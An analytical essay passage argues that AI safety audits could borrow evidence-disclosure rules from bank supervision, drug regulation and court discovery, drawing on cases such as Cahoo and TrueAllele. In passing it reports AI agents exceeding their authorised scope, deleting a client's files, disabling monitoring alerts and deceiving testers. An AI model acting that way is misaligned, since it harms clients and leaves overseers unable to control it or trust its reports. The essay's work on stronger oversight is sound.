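Banks also can't choose a cheaper or friendlier examiner, even though their fees fund the OCC. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic, which pays Accenture directly, said such work should be funded from "pooled or government sources" in the long term. A compulsory levy on all large developers would work like the OCC's fees. It would also help answer critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser, who doubts that METR is independent, given its links to Anthropic employees or investors.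 METR says it accepts nothing from developers or their executives.

Punishing leaks, as bank law does, is a better way to protect customer data than withholding it from auditors. Under *18 USC 1906* (OpenJurist), a bank examiner who reveals the names of borrowers, or the collateral for their loans, to unauthorised people commits a crime. Examiners can therefore read the loan files. If auditors of AI developers faced a similar penalty, a developer could show them how an agent had deleted a client's files.

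METR has one advantage over bank examiners, in that it can tell the public what it finds. Bank supervision is confidential, partly because news of a problem could start a run on the bank. This secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to notice when supervisors are doing less. *US regulators cancel bank exams as Trump rollback gathers pace* (2025), a Reuters article published in Khaleej Times, reported that US regulators had postponed, reduced or cancelled some examinations and were setting a narrower scope for others from the outset. Most of the changes concerned secondary matters, such as risks to banks' reputations, but some affected examinations of critical matters.

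Even examiners who find a problem may not get it fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. The Fed's examiners had found many of the bank's weaknesses but not forced it to correct them quickly enough. METR has no power to force Anthropic to correct anything, so its findings lead to changes only if Anthropic, a regulator or the public acts on them.

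### Privileged documents

K&L Gates notes that most US courts reject "selective waiver", the idea that a company can show a privileged document to the government and still withhold it from everyone else. Banks are an exception. Under a federal statute, 12 U.S.C. 1828(x), a bank that submits information to its supervisor in the course of supervision keeps any privilege it could claim against anyone else. Lathrop GPM's *Protection for Privileged Information Disclosed to CFPB Clarified* explains that, without this protection, a bank might have to choose between obeying its supervisor and keeping its privilege.

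With a similar rule, the developer in the authorised-scope example could show the auditor the lawyers' report that cleared the agent without having to give it to an opponent in court. A contract between the developer and the auditor couldn't achieve this, because it wouldn't bind the opponent. Arguing that the audit left the developer no choice wouldn't help much either. When the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lost its privilege by giving documents to defence auditors, the court held that it had acted voluntarily, even if it made that choice when it became a defence contractor, according to Mondaq's *Disclosure of Privileged Communications and Work Product to Regulators*. A developer that invites an auditor in has an even weaker argument that it was compelled to disclose.

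A law for AI would have to name the auditors it covers. The version of the bank rule quoted in Mondaq's *Dodd-Frank Update CFPB Treatment of Privileged Information* did not mention the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, so the Bureau had to argue that it had the same authority as the agencies the rule did list. Congress added it by name in 2012. A private organisation such as METR would find it much harder to argue that the term "Federal banking agency" covered it.

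Lawyers disagree about whether bank examiners can demand privileged documents or only accept those that banks offer. JD Supra's *What's Privilege Got to Do With It* tells in-house lawyers that bank regulators can interview them in full and examine their records. A law firm's white paper, NYU's *Banking Regulators’ Examination Authority Does Not Override Attorney-Client Privilege*, disagrees, and the OCC's own rules for enforcement cases treat privileged documents as off limits.

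The dispute matters much more for a report that found a violation than for exculpatory evidence, because a developer would want to share a favourable report if it could do so safely. A law that protected privilege in audits should therefore stop developers from sharing only the reports that clear them.

### Unfavourable drug trials

The Observer opinion piece *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) compares frontier developers to pharmaceutical laboratories, which are free to experiment but must have a drug tested for safety before it reaches pharmacies. The comparison is about when to release a model, but medicines law's rules on what a company must hand over are more useful to an auditor.

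Annex I to the EU's medicines directive, Directive 2001/83/EC, requires an application to include all information relevant to evaluating a drug, "whether favourable or unfavourable to the product", including details of incomplete or abandoned trials. After approval, the company must still pass on new results, positive or negative. US rules likewise require applicants to describe any other data relevant to a drug's safety and effectiveness, whatever the source, including unpublished papers.

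No frontier AI law has an equivalent rule. Under such a rule, a developer making the authorised-scope claim would have to submit the ticket about the billing system along with the logs that looked clean. It would also have to submit any test in which an agent exceeded its scope, and explain why staff had stopped a test halfway. If it found another violation a month after the audit, it would have to report that too.

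The rule would need to define the product. A drug's chemical composition stays the same from one trial to the next, but a developer may train dozens of versions of a model before it releases one. If the duty covered only the released version, a developer could leave out an earlier version that had deceived its testers.

A drug company that breaks these duties can face a heavy penalty. In 2012 GlaxoSmithKline pleaded guilty in the US to failing to report safety data on its diabetes drug Avandia, and agreed to a criminal fine of about $243 million for that offense. By comparison, the maximum penalty for a first violation of the Illinois AI law is $1 million. Even with large fines, a legal duty doesn't guarantee disclosure, since the government said GlaxoSmithKline had left out the data for years.

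Trial registration helps a regulator notice such omissions. It also allowed researchers to count the antidepressant trials that were never published in journals. Under the EU's Clinical Trials Regulation, a company generally can't use a new trial to support an application unless it publicly registered the trial before the trial began. The sponsor must also submit a summary of the results within a year of the trial's end, whatever the outcome.

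An AI auditor could adopt the first of these rules without a law, by counting a test in the developer's favour only if the developer had registered it before running it. A developer planning twenty tests would have to register them all to be sure of getting credit for the clean results, because it wouldn't know in advance which tests would produce them. Failed tests would still count against the developer, whether or not it had registered them.

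Software could register each test automatically when someone starts it, recording the model's version, the purpose and the time. Registering every test by hand would be impractical, since engineers run many small ones to see whether their code works. The auditor could hold a confidential copy of the register, so that competitors learned nothing from it and the developer couldn't delete an entry after a bad result. Engineers might still try out a test informally and register it only once they expected the model to pass, so the auditor would need to compare the register with the computing records.

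Someone also has to follow up on missing results. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials that were due to report under US law. Only 41% had reported within the one-year deadline, and 36% had not reported at all, although the law allows fines of thousands of dollars a day for late reporting. The researchers could at least identify the missing results because the trials were on a public list.

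## What do the disclosure rules of courts offer?

Unlike an auditor working under a contract, a judge can order a company to hand over documents it would rather withhold, and can punish it for destroying them. But court rules also require each side to disclose, list and preserve certain material without waiting for an order, and an audit contract or a regulator could impose many of the same requirements.

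Some authors have already borrowed from the courts. Cen and Alur apply the ideas of presumption and burden of proof to AI audits, and Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) proposes a test for judges deciding how much access to an AI system a party to a lawsuit should get. The audit versions of the other court rules below are illustrations, not proposals by these authors.

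### What prosecutors must hand over

In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors violate due process if they withhold evidence that is favourable to the accused and material to guilt or punishment, even if they act in good faith. John Brady had admitted taking part in a robbery that ended in murder, but said his companion did the killing. The prosecution had withheld from Brady's lawyer a statement in which the companion admitted this. Later rulings extended the duty to disclose to evidence that only the police know about and to evidence the defence never requested.

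Evidence is "material" in this sense only if there is a reasonable probability that disclosing it would have changed the outcome. A prosecutor has to guess this before the trial, and one who is sure the accused is guilty will tend to think a stray witness statement would change nothing. A developer that is sure its models are safe would probably reason the same way about a strange log.

The UK's Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996 sets a lower threshold. In England and Wales, the prosecutor must disclose anything that "might reasonably be considered capable of undermining" the prosecution's case or of helping the accused, and the duty continues throughout the trial. Under the Act's code of practice, investigators must follow reasonable lines of inquiry, whether they point towards or away from the suspect. They must also list relevant material the prosecution doesn't plan to use.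 The defence can ask the court to order disclosure of an item on the list, and a judge decides whether the public interest justifies keeping something secret.

An AI auditor could use such a list to check that the evidence is complete, because it would include abandoned tests as well as the ones the developer relies on. But the list only helps if someone examines the items on it properly. In December 2017, Liam Allan's rape trial in London collapsed when it emerged that the police had not disclosed tens of thousands of messages from the complainant's phone, some of which supported his defence.

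### A duty that covers both kinds of evidence

Criminal disclosure rules exist because a prosecutor who wants a conviction has a reason to hide exculpatory evidence. The Brady rule, for example, requires prosecutors to disclose evidence favourable to the defendant. A developer wants the auditor to clear it, so it usually has a reason to hide incriminating evidence. Suppose a developer claims that no agent acted outside its authorised scope. If audits copied the Brady rule literally, the developer would have to produce a manager's approval for an agent in the billing system, which it would gladly do anyway, but not a ticket reporting that agent. Audit rules should instead copy the principle that whoever holds the evidence must disclose what harms its own case.

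Criminal law doesn't apply that principle to the accused, who may stay silent. However, companies in the United States, unlike individual engineers, have no constitutional privilege against self-incrimination, so that privilege would not stop a legislature from imposing the duty on a developer.

Civil courts in England impose something close to a two-sided duty. Under "standard disclosure", a party must disclose the documents it relies on, those that harm its own case and those that support its opponent's. It must also sign a statement that it understands this duty and has carried it out to the best of its knowledge. Anyone who signs without honestly believing the statement risks punishment for contempt of court. In US federal courts, the initial disclosures cover only what a party may use to support its own case, and the opponent has to ask for the rest.

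For an audit, the duty might require the developer to hand over, without being asked, anything it knows of or could find by a reasonable search that might support or undermine the claim. The developer would also have to list any relevant material it was withholding, with reasons. In the billing example, the auditor would receive the ticket and the manager's approval. It might not receive the lawyers' investigation, which is privileged, but would learn that the investigation existed.

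Enforcing this duty would be harder than writing it. If prosecutors break the Brady rule, a court can overturn the conviction, but only if the defence finds out what they withheld, which may take years. An auditor that discovered a breach could withdraw its opinion and say why. But it shouldn't be the only enforcer, because an auditor that hopes to be invited back may be reluctant to accuse the company it audits. A regulator that can impose fines would not have this problem.

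### Requests, lists and sanctions

In the discovery process of a US civil lawsuit, each side chooses what to request from the other. Under Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the material must be relevant to a claim or defence, and the request must be proportional to the needs of the case. To assess proportionality, the judge weighs the importance of the issues, the burden of the request, the parties' resources and their relative access to the information. This last factor would usually favour an AI auditor over a developer.

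A party that withholds privileged documents must describe them well enough for the other side to assess the claim of privilege, usually in a "privilege log". Under Rule 34, a party that objects to a request must also state whether it is withholding anything because of the objection. An audit contract could easily include the same rule. A developer that objected to a request as too broad would then have to say whether it was withholding anything as a result, such as four incident reports, so the auditor would know what to contest.

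*Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, a sex discrimination case that Cen and colleagues cite as a model for AI disputes, shows how a judge can control the cost of disclosure. Laura Zubulake wanted emails that the bank had stored on backup tapes, which were expensive to restore. The judge first ordered the bank to restore five tapes of her choice. These contained relevant emails, so the judge ordered the bank to restore the rest and made Zubulake pay a quarter of the cost. An auditor could use the same method for old agent logs, as long as the auditor picked the sample.

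It later emerged that UBS employees had deleted relevant emails, and the judge told the jury it could infer that the missing emails would have hurt the bank. The jury awarded Zubulake about $29 million in 2005. Since 2015, Rule 37 has allowed this inference for lost electronic records only if the party that lost them meant to deprive its opponent of them, not if it was merely careless. Some agent activity is missing from the Hugging Face transcripts because environments were reset. Under this rule, the gap would justify such an inference only if someone had reset the environments to get rid of evidence.

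This is narrower than the inference Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw from an unjustified refusal. But courts can be severe about refusals too. If a party disobeys an order to produce evidence, the judge can treat the disputed facts as proven against it. The difference is that the judge has already heard and rejected the party's reasons. An audit contract could provide for a similar step by naming a neutral expert to review disputed documents in private.

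| Court tool | What an audit contract could copy | What needs a judge or regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Requests chosen by the opponent | The auditor picks the records and the developer answers by a deadline | Forcing an answer, or getting records from a cloud provider that signed nothing |
| Privilege logs and statements of what a party is withholding | A list of withheld items with dates, authors and reasons | A binding ruling on whether the privilege applies |
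| Protective orders, which limit who may read or use evidence | A rule that only named members of the audit team may read certain files | Punishment for contempt if someone leaks them |
| Court-appointed experts | A neutral expert whom both sides accept in advance | An expert whom the developer can't refuse |
| Sanctions for destroyed records | A notice to preserve records, and a right to report their loss | Fines, or a binding adverse inference |

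### Why access can fail even in court

Cen and colleagues studied lawsuits over AI and older automated systems, and found that many were settled or dismissed before trial. They describe a "Catch-22" in which one side can't show why it needs evidence without seeing some of it, and the other side needn't provide any until that need is clear. They call this the "privatization of proof". They found cases through their own knowledge, a casebook, news reports and legal databases, so their collection doesn't show how common the problem is across all AI lawsuits.

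TrueAllele is a program that estimates how likely it is that a DNA sample contains a particular person's DNA. Defendants have asked for its source code in 24 proceedings, and courts refused to order disclosure in 21. In one of those cases, a California appeals court thought that published descriptions of the method were enough. A New Jersey court disagreed in another case. It noted that the developer or law enforcement bodies had carried out 35 of the 36 validation studies, and that an independent review of a similar program's code had found an error that no validation study had revealed.

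Before that ruling, TrueAllele's developer had offered to let a reviewer read the code, but only under video surveillance at the prosecutor's office, with no electronic devices and only handwritten notes. The reviewer would have faced an automatic $1 million fine for a breach. The court found that these terms made meaningful review impossible. Illinois's AI law lets a developer forbid its auditor from taking even handwritten notes.

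A judge can't order a search of files that nobody has mentioned. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a copyright case over the training of Meta's Llama models, company witnesses denied that certain 2022 download logs existed, but Meta produced them in April 2025. The plaintiffs learned of a database of internal approvals only because a document Meta had given them linked to it. An auditor tracing a model's lineage may likewise find a missing version through a reference in a document the developer has handed over.

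### The *Cahoo* case

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan used a computer system called MiDAS to accuse people of unemployment benefit fraud without human involvement. The state's Auditor General later reviewed more than 22,000 of the system's fraud findings and concluded that 93% did not involve fraud, according to Cen and colleagues. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, wrongly accused people sued state officials and the contractors that built MiDAS, including FAST Enterprises.

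In November 2018 FAST subpoenaed the state for eight categories of documents. By August 2019 it had "received very little in response", and the judge ordered the state to produce the documents promptly, according to the court's order in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2019). Cen and colleagues report that the state had volunteered only 11 emails and no privilege log. They say the accused claimants had asked for the documentation of MiDAS's decision rules, but the court granted the order they cite to FAST, one of the defendants.

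The difference matters because FAST presumably wanted the records for its own defence. An AI developer could be in the same position if the evidence that cleared its agent belonged to a customer or a government agency. Neither a disclosure duty on the developer nor its contract with an auditor would cover those records, but a court could subpoena them.

The contractors were also less open about their own records than about the state's. They said the system's decision rules were trade secrets, and the state's unemployment agency said privacy law protected claimants' files. The court rejected both arguments. The agency then estimated that just checking the contractors' emails for privileged material would cost $1.5 million. The judge did not accept this cost as a reason to withhold the emails, partly because the party that holds the documents controls the cost of reviewing them.

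Because the agency controlled the data, it could also propose a very slow way of producing it. Its staff would open each claimant's record in MiDAS, print every screen and scan the pages. The defendants' lawyers said that a single database query could export the same information. The judge couldn't tell who was right without hearing from both sides' IT staff, but ruled that the party that knows the data must take the lead in proposing how to search it. By then the agency had lost the mailboxes of several contractor employees, some after it had been told to preserve records, and the court ordered a witness to answer questions about the deletions under oath.

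The claimants' expert on algorithms never testified, because their lawyers had not met the disclosure rules for experts. The case settled in 2023, with $180,000 for four people. The Auditor General produced the only systematic measure of MiDAS's error rate, and a federal appeals court relied on it. On the error rate, an official auditor who could review thousands of files helped the claimants more than years of court-ordered disclosure did.

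### A test for disputed requests

Cen and colleagues propose three steps for judges. First, the judge lets the request go ahead only if the party couldn't prove its case with the access it already has but could with everything its opponent has. Second, the judge divides the benefit of the requested access by the risk to the party that would provide it. The request passes if this ratio is at least as high as the ratio for the minimum access needed to reproduce the elements of the legal claim. Third, the party holding the evidence may offer a substitute, such as supervised testing, that is equally useful for proving the claim and doesn't lower the ratio. That party could even accept an adverse inference instead of providing access.

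In an audit, the developer's safety claim could replace the legal claim. An auditor checking that no agent exceeded its scope would be entitled to at least the logs and the job schedule. Confidentiality would count as a risk at the second step and could justify a substitute at the third, but the developer couldn't use it as a blanket reason to refuse.

The second step is flawed because it favours low-risk evidence over sensitive evidence that may reveal much more. Suppose, using invented figures, that the logs and schedule have a benefit of 10 and a risk of 2, a ratio of 5. The auditor also wants staff messages, which have a benefit of 30 and a risk of 10. Their ratio is only 3, so the request fails, even though their benefit exceeds their risk by 20, compared with 8 for the logs and schedule. It would be better to ask whether the extra benefit justifies the extra risk.

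### Cost, volume and the temptation to know less

The $1.5 million estimate in *Cahoo* is more than Brundage and colleagues expect a typical AAL-2 audit to cost, and it covered only reviewing some emails for privilege. Lawsuits are also slow. FAST waited nine months for an order, and a frontier developer might replace the model being audited in that time. An auditor that copied discovery in full would spend much of its budget on arguments between lawyers, so it makes more sense to copy the lists and sampling than the motions and hearings.

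Broad requests can also harm people who have nothing to do with the dispute. In the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, a court ordered the company in May 2025 to preserve ChatGPT's outputs even when users had deleted their chats. The order ended that September, apart from some narrower duties, but in December the court ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million anonymised logs. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds. The newspaper needed the logs because they might show ChatGPT reproducing its articles, but an auditor could usually request far fewer.

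Disclosure rules can give a company a reason to create less evidence. When disabled people in Idaho sued over a tool that set their care budgets, they asked for records of accuracy tests. Cen and colleagues report that the state had never done any, and had received legal advice to halt testing and improvements during the lawsuit. In a case about possible bias in hiring software, the company Workday said it had no evaluation data, and the court accepted this. Workday also withheld internal audit documents as privileged. A duty to disclose test results is therefore of little use unless developers are also required to run specific tests and keep specific records.

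### When audit evidence ends up in a lawsuit

Developers also worry that candour will be used against them, and California's suit against OpenAI gives them some reason to. Early in October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that more capable models were harder to supervise. The complaint cites both, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI also supplied the figure of 80 incidents when it told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

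The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalties would total $400,000. The state also wants the profits from the alleged misconduct and changes to how OpenAI operates, which could cost the company far more. A public interest law group had already sued OpenAI over the same breach in September, according to Atkins (2026), in *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

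But OpenAI's disclosures also help its defence. Its spokesperson answered the suit by pointing to the company's technical report and the independent investigation it had published. The state's complaint also criticises OpenAI for disclosing too little. At the end of September, Attorney General Rob Bonta had served a subpoena for information about cybersecurity incidents, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The complaint says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, which takes the quotation from CyberScoop. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office and will continue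 to do so.

If the complaint is accurate, OpenAI had shown METR's investigators more of the underlying evidence by August than the state's attorney general had received by mid-November. One likely reason is that METR could criticise OpenAI but not sue it. If prosecutors could routinely obtain an auditor's files, developers might treat auditors as cautiously as they treat prosecutors.

Agencies and prosecutors still have an advantage, because a company can't simply decline to take part. In June 2026 a coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for documents on subjects including its models, policies and handling of health data (Lyn, 2026, *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general*). The Federal Trade Commission can order companies to answer questions even when it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. It did so in September 2025, when it asked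 seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children. An agency could ask every frontier developer for a list of its abandoned tests and compare the answers, which an auditor with only one company's permission couldn't do.

A law could also limit how courts use audit evidence. US law bars the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's air accident reports in civil suits for damages, although courts generally admit the investigators' factual findings. A similar rule for AI would keep an auditor's opinions out of damages cases but leave the agent logs available to anyone the agents had harmed. It would need to be broader than the aviation rule to cover a case like California's, which seeks penalties and court orders instead of damages.

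Auditors may become targets of discovery too. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed Encode and The Midas Project, two non-profits that had criticised its restructuring. It demanded their communications with former OpenAI employees and others, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, called this an intimidation tactic. OpenAI said the demands were part of its legal dispute with Elon Musk and that it wanted to know whether its critics had ties to competitors. A party to a lawsuit could make a similar demand for an auditor's interview notes, and a confidentiality clause in the audit contract would not necessarily block it. An engineer who privately told an auditor that she had switched off a monitor might then be named in a court file.
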